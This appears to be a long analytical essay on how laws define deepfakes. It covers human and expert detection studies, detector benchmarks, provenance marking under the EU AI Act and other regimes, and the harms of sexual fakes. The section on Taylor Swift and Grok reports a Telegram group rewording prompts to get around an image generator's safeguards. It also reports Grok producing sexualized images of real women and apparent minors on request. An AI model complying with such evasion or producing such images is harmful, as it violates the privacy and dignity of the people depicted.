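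The super-recognizers seem to have used a real cue. Generated faces tend to have unusually average proportions, and the super-recognizers, unlike the volunteers, were more likely to call such faces artificial. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognizers raised their accuracy considerably, while pooling the volunteers' answers did not help, because each volunteer's answer contained almost no information. If eight people judge independently and each is right 57.3% of the time, their majority (with ties broken by a coin toss) is right about 66% of the time. If each is right 50.7% of the time, the majority is right only about 51.5% of the time.

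Skill with faces may also be narrow. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognizers did no better than other people at spotting deepfake videos. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) reports that skill at detecting AI faces does not imply skill at detecting AI voices. A relevant job does not guarantee skill either, since passport officers make about as many errors as the public when they compare photographs of unfamiliar faces.

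### What a short lesson adds

Gray and colleagues gave new participants a five-minute lesson that pointed out flaws such as a badly rendered hairline and let them practise with feedback. Trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the synthetic faces and reached a d′ of 0.74. Trained ordinary participants caught 51% but had a d′ of −0.07, so the lesson only brought them up to chance. The lesson also depended on flaws that a careful forger can avoid by discarding the worst images.

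*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* comes closer to professional work. Its participants were 32 U.S. government intelligence analysts. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson on the mistakes that image generators make, and then judged 40 more. They had no time limit and spent an average of 27 seconds per image. The researchers split the images into two sets and varied which set analysts saw first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like learning.

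The published result is an accuracy of 72% before the lesson and 9 percentage points more after it. Most of the reported gain is on real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, against a statistically insignificant 4 points on AI-generated ones. But the coefficient that the researchers report as the effect of training does not measure it. Their regression implies these accuracies:

| Analysts | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
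|---|---|---|
| Started with set A | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) |
| Started with set B | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) |

The published 9 points is the difference between one group's gain of 1 point and the other's gain of 10. Both groups had the same lesson, and set A was easier before and after it, so the difference mainly reflects the images. The effect of the lesson is the average of the two gains, about 5.5 points, which raised accuracy from 70% to about 76%.

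The same calculation gives a gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones, the reverse of the published pattern. This fits the small shift in the analysts' criterion towards answering "AI". The lesson did improve their judgment, but there is little basis for claiming that it mainly taught them to trust real photographs.

Forensic experience helped up to a point. Before the lesson, analysts with no experience were 62.7% accurate, compared with 74.5% for those with less than a year and 73.9% for those with more than a year. The inexperienced analysts wrongly called 43.9% of real images AI-generated, compared with 28.5% to 32.0% for the other groups, which fits the idea that experts know better what real photographs look like. The lesson raised the inexperienced group's accuracy by 9.2 points and the most experienced group's by 2.0, closing most of the gap between them. Each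 group had only about ten people, so these figures are rough.

Another kind of training has produced much larger gains. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to attend to overall impressions, such as how symmetrical or memorable a face is, instead of hunting for flaws. Every participant improved. In one test, their accuracy at picking the AI face out of three rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%, according to the researchers' own article, reprinted by Child Mags.

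A team in Canada replicated the result. However, in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says that the researchers still need to find out whether the training works on faces from generators other than StyleGAN, and that they are working to make its benefits last. The training may not work on newer generators. In the study of faces and voices, which used images from a newer type of generator, participants rated real faces as less distinctive than synthetic ones. Someone who had learned to distrust unremarkable faces could end up rejecting real people.

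### Why the Supreme Court rejected an expert test

In *Gorham Company v. White* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether an expert or an ordinary observer should judge if two designs for spoon and fork handles were "substantially" alike. The silversmiths Gorham & Co. had patented a popular design, and a rival named White was selling handles that looked much the same.

In *Gorham Manuf'g Co. v. White* (1870), an expert for White listed fifteen differences between Gorham's handle and White's first design. The trial judge, in the New York circuit court, thought this was the right way to compare them. He wanted the opinion of someone in the trade who had examined the two articles side by side, and dismissed the casual buyer's observation as "worthless". He also asked what "an ordinary observer" meant and how such a person was supposed to examine the articles. Legislators who write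 "reasonable person" into deepfake laws have still not settled these questions.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision, with three justices dissenting. It held that a design infringes a patent if it would deceive an ordinary observer who gives it the attention a buyer usually gives. The Court reasoned that imitations do not deceive experts. An experienced artist can tell any counterfeit banknote from a real one, it said, so a test based on experts would find hardly any imitations. The harm came when buyers mistook White's spoons for Gorham's, and those buyers were not experts. A later appeals court, in *Graff, Washbourne & Dunn v. Webster* (1912), quoted the Court's conclusion that an imitator should not escape through differences "observable by experts, but not noticed by ordinary observers".

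The argument applies well to deepfakes. A cloned voice that persuades a grandmother to send money does harm even if an examiner could identify it as fake in ten minutes. An expert standard would exempt that recording. It would also let forgers stay within the law by leaving in a small flaw that only an examiner would find.

The evidence in *Gorham* also anticipated modern experiments on warnings. Charles Tiffany, the head of Tiffany & Co., had sold forks and spoons for more than twenty-five years, but he testified that he might be misled if nobody pointed out the difference to him. Another expert witness thought the handles had the same design until he laid them side by side. Part of an expert's advantage therefore comes from knowing that there is something to find, and an examiner who receives a disputed file always knows that.

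### The case for an expert trigger

Ordinary viewers' mistakes can be corrected as long as someone can tell that the item is fake. A newsroom can then publish a correction, a platform can add a label and a court can exclude an exhibit. If specialists cannot tell either, examining the image further will not correct the error. An expert test shows when fakes have reached that point, while a test based on the public does not distinguish a fake that AFP can expose within hours from one that nobody can expose.

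Under the draft Rule 901(c), a defendant faced with a fabricated photograph would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the judge would make the other side prove that the photograph was authentic. If examiners found nothing wrong with it, the defendant would need other evidence, such as proof of being elsewhere at the time. Once a type of synthetic image regularly got past examiners, courts would have good reason to ask for more than a witness's word before admitting similar photographs. The expert standard is better suited to deciding how much proof an institution should demand than to deciding when to require a label or bring a criminal charge.

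Institutions do not depend entirely on what an image looks like. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake, somebody posted an AI-generated picture that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services but corrected the error without an image examiner. Courts can likewise question the photographer or ask for the original file, although they have fewer options when the event was private and the only witness is lying.

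The argument also assumes somebody will consult an expert. Tan and colleagues describe customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of spoiled goods to get refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were fake. No company will pay an examiner to study a photograph of rotten fruit. In such disputes, a clerk is in effect the last person to check, so whether an examiner could detect the fake makes no practical difference.

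### If experts are barely better

Both the Supreme Court's objection and the argument for an expert trigger assume that experts are much better than other people at telling synthetic images from real ones. The experiments only partly support this. The table puts their results on a common scale by converting Gray and colleagues' d′ values into the accuracy of an unbiased observer. The researchers drew the analysts' images from Kamali and colleagues' larger pool, and the public's score comes from that larger pool, so the comparison between analysts and the public is approximate.

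| Material | Ordinary people | Skilled or trained group |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces | 51% | 57% (super-recognizers) |
| StyleGAN3 faces | 40% | 50% (super-recognizers) |
| StyleGAN3 faces | 40% | 64% (trained super-recognizers) |
| Varied images from 2024 generators | about 75% | 70% (analysts before the lesson) |
| Varied images from 2024 generators | about 75% | 76% (analysts after the lesson) |

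Only people with both a rare talent and training had a large lead, and they had it on one kind of image. Analysts whose job includes judging whether images are authentic did not measurably outperform the public.

If experts' lead over ordinary viewers is that small, an expert standard loses most of its purpose. It should pick out a smaller and more dangerous group of fakes than the ordinary-viewer standard does, but an examiner who misses nearly everything the public misses will pick out nearly the same group, at much greater cost. The Supreme Court's objection also weakens, because the expert standard would then excuse few convincing imitations.

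The expert standard leaves a dispute over whose expert to believe. In *Gorham*, the two sides called equal numbers of witnesses, most of them from the trade or used to inspecting designs. White's witnesses swore that the handles were substantially different, while most of Gorham's swore that they were substantially the same. A defendant accused of publishing an undetectable deepfake would similarly need only one credible examiner who could point to a flaw.

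None of these experiments tested a professional examiner with forensic tools, so such an examiner may still be far better at detection than everyone in the table. The closest participants were about ten analysts with more than a year of forensic experience, who viewed images on a web page without those tools. If examiners are far better, much of their advantage probably comes from their tools, and the standard is then only as dependable as the tools are.

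## The forensic-tool standard and rules based on origin

If an examiner's advantage over the public comes mostly from software, a lawmaker might leave out the examiner and rely on the software. A rule can use a detector in two ways. It can apply to clips based on their detector scores. Or it can set a different standard, such as what a reasonable person would believe, and use the detector to find clips that probably meet it.

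The forensic-tool standard makes a detector's score the legal threshold, and it can work in either direction. A law could cover synthetic media that software cannot tell from authentic media, on the theory that nobody will be able to expose them later. Enforcers would then need some other way to find them. A law could instead cover whatever the software flags. Every false alarm would then count as synthetic in law, and a woman whose genuine video was flagged would have no defence. If the score were only evidence, she could rebut it with the original file or a witness.

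### What detectors look for

Many generators build a picture by removing noise in steps and enlarging the result, which leaves faint patterns in the finest detail. Some detectors search for those patterns. Others pass each frame through a general-purpose image model and use a small classifier trained on its output. Video detectors may measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. The newest kind uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, to judge whether a scene makes sense.

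A detector learns the traces left by the generators it was trained on, and a new generator may leave different ones. Partly for that reason, the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did much worse on DF26 than on manipulated faces. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* reports a similar drop for fabricated footage of wars and disasters. Seven conventional detectors had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public test collections, but their average AUROCs on the new videos were between 0.44 and 0.57.

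Compression separately reduces detectors' accuracy. Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and *DailyBench* (2026), a test of image detectors on current generators, concludes that this suppresses traces many detectors rely on. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measures the loss in balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on real and synthetic images. Under heavy JPEG compression, the detector GAPL fell from 91% to 75% and another, DDA, fell from 85% to 71%. Shrinking the images to half size didn't reduce GAPL's accuracy but lowered DDA's by about 10 points. The paper's own detector, CuRe, lost only about 2 points under the same compression, so large losses aren't inevitable, although developers' own tests tend to favor their detectors.

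Each repost compresses a video again. In the crisis-video study, simulating this recompression reduced the share of fakes caught by detectors based on vision-language models from 46.0% to 1.4%.

### The Reality Perception Gap study

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, combined new generators and repeated compression in one test of 10,000 videos, about 70% of them synthetic. More than half of the source footage came from YouTube videos of crime, disasters, surveillance and war. Some real clips had ordinary camera faults, such as drifting autofocus or grain in low light. The researchers made the fakes with three generators that continued from the first frame of a real video, and with other software that replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended a real clip.

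They then re-encoded every video with settings taken from real uploads to six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X. They did this once for 40% of the clips and 5, 10 or 20 times for the rest. They also stripped the files' metadata and changed the speed or framing of some clips, so that neither software nor viewers could rely on superficial clues.

The researchers tested 18 detectors, eleven of them conventional and seven built on vision-language models. All have public code, and none is a system that a platform runs. The researchers compared the share of fakes each detector caught when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag only 1% of real clips. The best, WaveRep, caught 14.1%, and Skyra-RL caught 11.4%. Five others caught between 3% and 4%. The remaining eleven caught less than 2%, which is close to the 1% that random scores would catch.

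A regulator choosing a detector by AUROC would have picked D3 over WaveRep, because D3 had the highest score, 0.69 against WaveRep's 0.64. But D3 caught only 1.3% of fakes at the 1% setting. It gave its most suspicious scores to real clips nearly as often as to fakes, so even with a strict cut-off it could hardly be used to accuse anyone safely.

To find out why detectors failed, Liu and colleagues scored the same videos before and after re-encoding. WaveRep, which relies on fine detail, had an AUROC of 0.93 on the clean files and roughly 0.5, or chance, after five rounds. Skyra-RL, which judges the content of the scene, scored 0.74 on another benchmark but 0.63 on the new videos before any re-encoding. Re-encoding lowered its score by only another 0.06. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout.

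These results suggest that the 14.1% is too pessimistic for a platform that scans files as they first arrive, since six clips in ten had been through at least five rounds. Platforms' private detectors may also be better than public ones. But a forger can re-encode a file on purpose before uploading it, so the lower figure is the safer estimate for deliberate deception.

The errors were also concentrated in particular kinds of video. D3 wrongly flagged real clips with camera faults 39 percentage points more often than other real clips. Ivy-xDetector, which uses a vision-language model, caught about a third as many fakes of war, crime and disaster as of other subjects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor picture quality and chaotic motion that people expect in such footage. An overall error rate would not show that some detectors fail most on smartphone recordings and others on fabricated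 emergencies.

For comparison with human viewers, 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists (graduate students and industry researchers) judged 22 of the clips, 12 synthetic and 10 real. The undergraduates caught 45.5% of the fakes and judged 55.0% of all the clips correctly, while the specialists caught 33.3% and judged 52.1% correctly. It follows that the undergraduates called about 34% of the real clips fake and the specialists about 25%.

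Both groups were therefore slightly better than guessing, but the paper obscures this by comparing their accuracy with that of someone who calls every clip fake. The specialists seem to have been more inclined than the students to judge clips real, but no better at telling real clips from fake ones. Thirteen people and 22 clips are too few to establish much more than that, and people who build AI systems aren't necessarily trained to examine evidence.

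### What 100,000 uploads would look like

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 uploads, 5% of them synthetic, and runs WaveRep at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 705 of the 5,000 fakes and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 real clips, so about 43% of its 1,655 flags are correct.

The clips the tool does not flag are a bigger problem. Of these 98,345 clips, 4,295 (4.4%) are synthetic. The platform knew before the scan that 5% of uploads were synthetic, so an unflagged clip is hardly more trustworthy than an unscanned one.

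Changing the cut-off or the detector replaces one problem with another. The table applies the study's published rates to the same uploads. "Default" is the cut-off the detector's developers supplied.

| Detector and cut-off | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, default | 595 | 475 | 56% |
| WaveRep, 1% false alarms | 705 | 950 | 43% |
| Skyra-RL, default | 1,375 | 2,375 | 37% |
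| D3, default | 3,695 | 41,705 | 8% |

For nine in ten flags to be right while WaveRep still caught 705 fakes, it could wrongly flag only about one real clip in 1,200. If human reviewers checked the flagged clips, performed like the undergraduates, and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, they would confirm about 321 of the 705 fakes and 319 of the 950 real clips. About half of the confirmed flags would still be wrong, and the reviewers would have cleared more than half of the fakes the software caught.

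Such results might be good enough for a platform that uses flags only to prompt review by a skilled person, but not for one that removes videos or imposes penalties based on a score alone. They are also a strong reason not to write the score into law. WaveRep might detect a synthetic video when it is first uploaded but miss it after five reposts, so the video's legal status would change although its content had not. A forger with the public code could also try different versions of a clip until one passed.

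### Marks instead of guesses

A detector of this kind infers from the picture whether AI made it. A generator can instead, when it makes the file, add a mark that software can later read. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output this way, whatever it looks like, so the rule is based on origin. It covers text as well as images, audio and video.

Providers must mark their output in a form that software can read and make available a means of detecting the mark. The European Commission says that meeting only one of these duties is not enough. Providers can use watermarks, which are hidden in the content, or metadata, which travels with the file, or other methods such as logging everything the system has made. The combination they choose must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. Robustness includes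 withstanding both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks.

The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has now passed. Providers do not have to mark what their systems made before August.

Article 50(2) has exceptions for systems that law enforcement may lawfully use, for tools that assist with standard editing, and for tools that do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission treats noise reduction, red-eye removal, minor cropping and blurring a face as edits that need no mark. The same applies to converting a black-and-white film to colour, although the software has to invent the colours. Replacing a face, imitating a particular person's voice and removing someone from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning all need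 a mark.

The Commission also excludes computer code, very short outputs, and material that only machines will process. In film and advertising production, only the final version needs a mark. Some internal industrial uses need no mark, as long as the output stays within the organisation.

The marks required by Article 50(2) do little to warn someone who has no suspicions. The Act requires people to receive the information by the time of first exposure, but for marks the Commission takes this to mean the moment when a person decides to check a file. A viewer who does not think to check learns nothing from the mark unless a platform reads it and displays a label.

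### China, India, South Korea and California

Other jurisdictions also distinguish hidden marks from notices that people can see, but they trigger the two in different ways.

| Jurisdiction | In force since | Hidden mark | Visible notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026 | AI made or substantially altered it | It would falsely appear authentic |
| China | September 2025 | AI made it | It comes from certain services, such as voice cloning or face swapping |
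| India | February 2026 | It looks real and could pass for a real person or event | Same test |
| South Korea | January 2026 | AI made it (a visible notice also suffices) | It is hard to distinguish from reality |
| California | August 2026 | A large provider's system made it | The user chooses to add one |

China's labelling measures come closest to a rule based only on origin. Platforms must check each file's metadata for a hidden mark and show a notice if they find one. If they find no mark but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. These graded labels let a platform use a detector without presenting the result as certain.

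India's rules define "synthetically generated information" partly by whether people are likely to perceive it as indistinguishable from a real person or event. This definition again raises the question of whose perception counts, even though the duties resemble those of an origin-based rule. Large social media companies must ask users to declare synthetic content and must use technical measures to check those declarations.

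South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses to disclose when generative AI made their output. If sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality, the Act also requires a notice that users can clearly recognize. The government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. Amendments passed in 2025 extend the law to large online platforms in January 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices in 2028.

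Only China requires a visible notice regardless of how real the content looks, though its rules use the type of service as a partial proxy for realism.

### YouTube's automatic labels

YouTube's labeling rule depends on both origin and realism. Since May 2026, YouTube has added a label itself if a creator has not said whether a video used AI and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use". YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists three grounds for an automatic label: the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or YouTube's detection software flagged the video. C2PA is an industry standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited.

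Creators on YouTube can usually reverse a label that is based on detection software. The label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own tools, if C2PA metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated, or if a human reviewer applied the label. YouTube therefore treats its detector's results as fallible evidence and a mark of origin as close to proof. This distinction is sensible if the detector's error rates are similar to those in the public tests, but YouTube's announcement gives no error rates for it.

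Letting creators reverse a label protects honest ones but also allows dishonest ones to reverse a correct label. YouTube can reapply the label by hand, and it warns that creators who repeatedly fail to disclose may have their videos removed or be excluded from its revenue-sharing programme.

YouTube's earlier disclosure rule covered realistic-seeming content that was "meaningfully altered or synthetically generated", whatever tool the creator had used. The current rule requires disclosure when creators use AI to make or meaningfully alter photorealistic content. A realistic fake made with conventional editing software is no longer clearly covered, although it would mislead viewers just as much.

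For music, YouTube relies on origin alone. In *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, Hutchinson (2026) reported on 14 October that the company had begun identifying AI-generated tracks on both its music service and its main app.

### When the camera is also an editor

An origin-based rule needs a boundary between making a picture and processing one, and modern cameras blur it. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) traces a photograph from the sensor to the finished file. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the others. The software then corrects for flaws in the lens, removes noise and adjusts the contrast. Phones also merge several exposures to keep detail in the sky and the shadows, and they join overlapping shots into panoramas. Viewers ordinarily accept the resulting images as photographs.

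Two phone features are harder to classify. Some Samsung phones recognize the moon and add detail that their cameras cannot capture. Meding and Sorge argue that the result is usually authentic, because the moon does look like that. But a Reddit user got the same effect by photographing a computer screen instead of the moon. Google's Best Take replaces faces in a group photograph with better ones from other shots in the same burst, so that everyone smiles with their eyes open. The shots can be up to ten seconds apart, and someone may have stopped smiling in between. The picture then shows a moment that never happened, and Meding and Sorge conclude that it may well be a deepfake under the Act.

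Meding and Sorge also found a gap in the Act's exception for minor alterations, which covers tools that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". They edited one photograph in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. The average change per pixel was identical. If "input data" means pixel values, and a tool has to meet only one of the two conditions, then a tool that adds a pistol is exempt because it changes few pixels. They recommended removing the words about input data.

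Under its 2026 guidelines, the Commission judges whether an alteration is substantial by its effect on meaning, style or intent, so the pistol would require a mark. The edits it lists as needing a mark also include face replacement and composite images that change how people or events appear. Best Take seems to be covered, though Google could argue that it replaces each face with the same person's own. A panorama that only widens the view presumably needs no mark. The guidelines do not mention the moon, which could count either as sharpening or as new content.

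The harder problem is that Article 50(2) applies to the company that provides the tool, yet the mark depends on whether the edit changes the picture's meaning. A phone maker can't know whether the stranger a customer erases from a photograph was a passing tourist or the only witness to an assault. The company could mark every picture edited with the eraser, which is easy but makes the mark less informative. Or it could judge each edit automatically, and would sometimes be wrong.

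Some people will not know that AI has altered their work. In 2025 PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that YouTube was applying AI enhancement to videos without their creators' consent. A creator of such a video could honestly but wrongly answer "no" when asked whether it involved AI.

### Does origin make indistinguishability irrelevant?

Supporters of origin-based rules can argue that if every generator marks its output, nobody needs to decide who would be fooled. The mark does not depend on how realistic the fake is, so the rule would still apply as generators improve. A hidden mark also lets software identify a fake that has no other detectable difference from a real picture. Based on their results, Liu and colleagues similarly expect detection without marks to stop working once generators match real video. They recommend building a signature into the generation process so that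 removing it ruins the picture.

This works only for generators whose operators cooperate. In DF26, the clips that students could not tell from real footage came from LTX 2.3, an open-source model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without going through its developer, and each LTX clip in DF26 took about three minutes to make on one data-centre chip. If a separate program adds the mark after generation, the person running the model can leave that program out.

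The AI Act does not exempt generators just for being open source. But the European Commission says that the duty to mark output does not cover free and open-source components, such as a model that is not a complete system by itself. The Commission only encourages developers of such components to build in marks. California's law exempts providers with a million monthly users or fewer, though from 2027 websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that lack the required disclosures. That could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it would not remove copies that people already have.

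Marks also get lost, since metadata can disappear when a platform re-encodes a file and does not survive when someone films a screen. A watermark in the image itself should last longer, but the AI Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. European platforms that only host other people's content have no duty under the Act to keep the marks, although the Commission strongly encourages them to. From 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping marks, and China already prohibits malicious removal.

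Even so, imperfect marks could do much better than current detectors. Suppose that, in the same 100,000 uploads, 80% of the 5,000 synthetic clips come from generators that mark their output, and 70% of those marks survive. Both percentages are invented for illustration. Software would find 2,800 synthetic clips, about four times as many as WaveRep caught, with very few false alarms. It would miss 2,200, or 2.3% of the uploads without a surviving mark. The missed clips would probably include most of those from people trying to deceive, who have the strongest reason to choose a generator that doesn't mark its output or to remove the mark.

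A mark can also mislead viewers about real events. Someone who wanted to discredit genuine footage could slightly alter it with an AI tool that marks its output, then circulate the marked copy. Software would correctly report that AI had altered the file, but viewers might wrongly conclude that the event never happened.

Under origin-based rules, a cooperating company marks AI-made files whether or not they can be distinguished from authentic ones. Lawmakers still have to decide which files need a visible notice, unless they are willing to label every AI-made cartoon and holiday picture. The rules also miss deception that doesn't involve AI, such as the real footage of a Serbian protest that was passed off as a pro-Duterte rally.

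## Harm without deception

Except for the origin-based rules, every test described so far depends on whether a fake would fool somebody. This makes sense when the harm comes from a false belief. But a sexual image made without a person's consent may harm her even if every viewer knows that software made it, and a test of realism would not protect her in that case.

### Taylor Swift and Grok

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, reports that people viewed them more than 45 million times. The images came from a Telegram group whose members had spent hours rewording prompts to get around the safeguards of Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Microsoft later said it had closed the loophole, and X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Before the end of the month, senators introduced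 the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue.

Mohlin describes the images as realistic but set in implausible scenes, and notes that people shared them anyway. The view count doesn't show how many viewers noticed that the scenes were implausible. Mohlin infers the harm to Swift from the nature of the images and does not quote her.

In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress the women in them. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

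Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. That month, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. One woman whose photograph users had altered told the BBC she felt dehumanised.

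Anyone reading one of these threads could see both the request and Grok's answer. Until somebody copied a picture elsewhere, few viewers can have thought it was a real photograph, so deception explains little of the harm. Many of the pictures probably fell outside the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* for another reason. The Act requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a picture of someone in underwear does not qualify.

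### Mohlin's argument

Mohlin objects to laws that apply the same test of realism to election fakes and intimate fakes. California and Alabama, for example, use nearly identical wording for both. Her argument has six steps:

1. People who misuse image generators have different aims in different settings. Google researchers found that those who make election fakes mainly want to manipulate opinion.
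2. An election fake harms the public by misleading voters, so it does harm only if it is realistic enough to mislead them.
3. A test of realism therefore suits election laws.
4. People make intimate fakes for their own gratification, and the people who view them know that they are fake.
5. An intimate fake harms the person depicted by violating her privacy and autonomy. A disclaimer or poor image quality does not reduce that violation.
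6. A test of realism therefore excuses intimate fakes that do exactly the harm the law should prevent.

The claim about motives is too strong, as Mohlin's own opening case illustrates. Patrick Carey, a young man in New York, put former classmates' faces into pornographic videos, posted them with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers, and encouraged strangers to contact them. Strangers were probably more likely to do so if they believed the videos were real. James Strahler, the first person convicted under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, sent images to his victim's mother. In both cases, the false belief that the material was real could have made the harm worse.

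This objection does not defeat the argument, which requires only that an intimate fake can do serious harm when nobody believes it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth step. To support that step, Mohlin notes that victims have called these images a form of digital rape, and that the Swift images spread even though they were implausible.

### Known fakes as a breach of privacy

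Keren-Paz (2025) defends that step more fully in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article on English civil law. It concerns "known fakes", intimate fakes that a reasonable viewer would recognize as fake because of their quality, their style or an accompanying disclaimer.

Keren-Paz starts with fakes that people believe. English courts already accept that a claim for misuse of private information can succeed whether the information is true or false. Keren-Paz explains this by comparing a private matter to a gene and the possible facts about it to alleles, the gene's different versions. If someone's naked body is private, so is every depiction of it, accurate or not.

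Ignoring truth also has a practical benefit, because victims do not have to argue about it. A gay teenager from a conservative religious family who wants to stop a newspaper from outing him would gain little from a law that first made him argue in court, in front of his parents, about whether the story was true. Likewise, a woman depicted in a fake nude should not have to discuss how closely it resembles her.

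This reasoning is harder to extend to known fakes, and Keren-Paz is openly unsure about it. Viewers who know a picture is fake don't believe they have learned something private, as deceived viewers do, so the picture may be closer to an opinion or a fantasy, and punishing it looks more like censorship. Keren-Paz replies that an opinion can still breach privacy if it uses a private matter as its material. A sexual fake works as an insult only because nudity and sex are private.

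The proposal has two limits. Keren-Paz would not make people liable for creating an intimate fake that they never share, because that would punish fantasy. A court would also still weigh privacy against free expression in each case. A 2015 concert leaflet about the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked likened her to a fascist and sexualized her. Keren-Paz considers the comparison fair, though vile, and the sexualization unfair because it had nothing to do with her views. A sexual caricature of a politician who had campaigned on other people's sexual conduct would be easier to justify.

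Older cases point the other way. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two television actors sued over a newspaper article that showed their faces on the bodies of people in a pornographic computer game. The text made clear that the pictures were fake. The actors accepted that someone who read the whole article would not think less of them, but argued that many people look only at the pictures. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to consider those readers separately, in effect rejecting a foreseeable-audience standard for defamation. Keren-Paz answers that the actors did not sue for breach of privacy, that English privacy law has since grown much stronger, and that the article presented the actors as victims.

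### What shows that a known fake does harm

Keren-Paz relies heavily on the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist targeted with a fake pornographic video intended to silence her. She could tell that the body wasn't hers, but doctors treated her in hospital for palpitations and anxiety, and she began to censor what she posted. Her case is strong evidence of harm, but weaker evidence that known fakes cause harm, because the people who harassed her may have believed the video was real.

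In survey research cited by Keren-Paz, Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace found that people considered even labelled deepfakes harmful, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. Respondents also rated unauthorized intimate fakes about as harmful as unauthorized real images. These results measure public opinion of the conduct, which matters to a legislature, but not what a label changes for the victim.

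Psychological experiments suggest that a disclaimer may not protect a reputation. Daniel Wegner found that the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" lowered people's opinion of Jeanie about as much as the sentence without "not". In a 2025 study by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker, satire lowered people's opinion of its target more than direct criticism did. Neither experiment used sexual images, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to sexual images that viewers know are fake.

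Victims' own accounts may be the best evidence. The television personality Paris Hilton says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Few people could believe that all of them are real, and Mohlin makes the same point about celebrities in general. Hilton still compares the experience to the leak of a real video when she was 19. No study mentioned here compares victims of labelled and unlabelled fakes, so the evidence better supports the claim that labels leave serious harm in place than the claim that they make no difference.

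### The Kissinger cartoon

If a known fake is harmful because it violates the person depicted, a legislature could drop the test of realism entirely, as Indiana did. Its law covers explicit images "created or modified" with software, a scope Mohlin considers too broad. In 1984 the magazine *The Nation* printed a sexual cartoon by David Levine that criticized the foreign policy of Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Mohlin argues that the same cartoon would be illegal in Indiana if Levine had drawn it on a computer.

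American courts can strike down a law that punishes a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech the state may legitimately punish. Mohlin thinks Indiana's law would almost certainly raise this problem. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft* rested partly on the same concern. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights protected sexual satire, holding that Austria had violated the right to free expression by banning a painting that placed a politician in a sexual scene.

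The objection is weaker against laws that cover only realistic images of real people. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, treating these laws as privacy protections. A court that followed those rulings would still have to decide whether a labelled fake reveals anything private, and Keren-Paz is unsure whether it does.

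### Realistic but not indistinguishable

Mohlin proposes defining the offence by what the image shows. Her definition covers media that appear to "realistically depict" an identifiable person with someone else's nude body parts, with computer-generated ones, or in sexual conduct that never took place. Florida and Minnesota have similar laws. The image need not be indistinguishable from a photograph, and a defendant could not rely on a disclaimer.

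Under Mohlin's test, jurors judge whether an image looks like a photograph or recording, whereas under an "indistinguishable" test they judge whether a viewer could tell it from an authentic one. An image with a malformed hand, an absurd background or "AI" printed across it can pass Mohlin's test and fail the "indistinguishable" test, while Kissinger's cartoon fails both.

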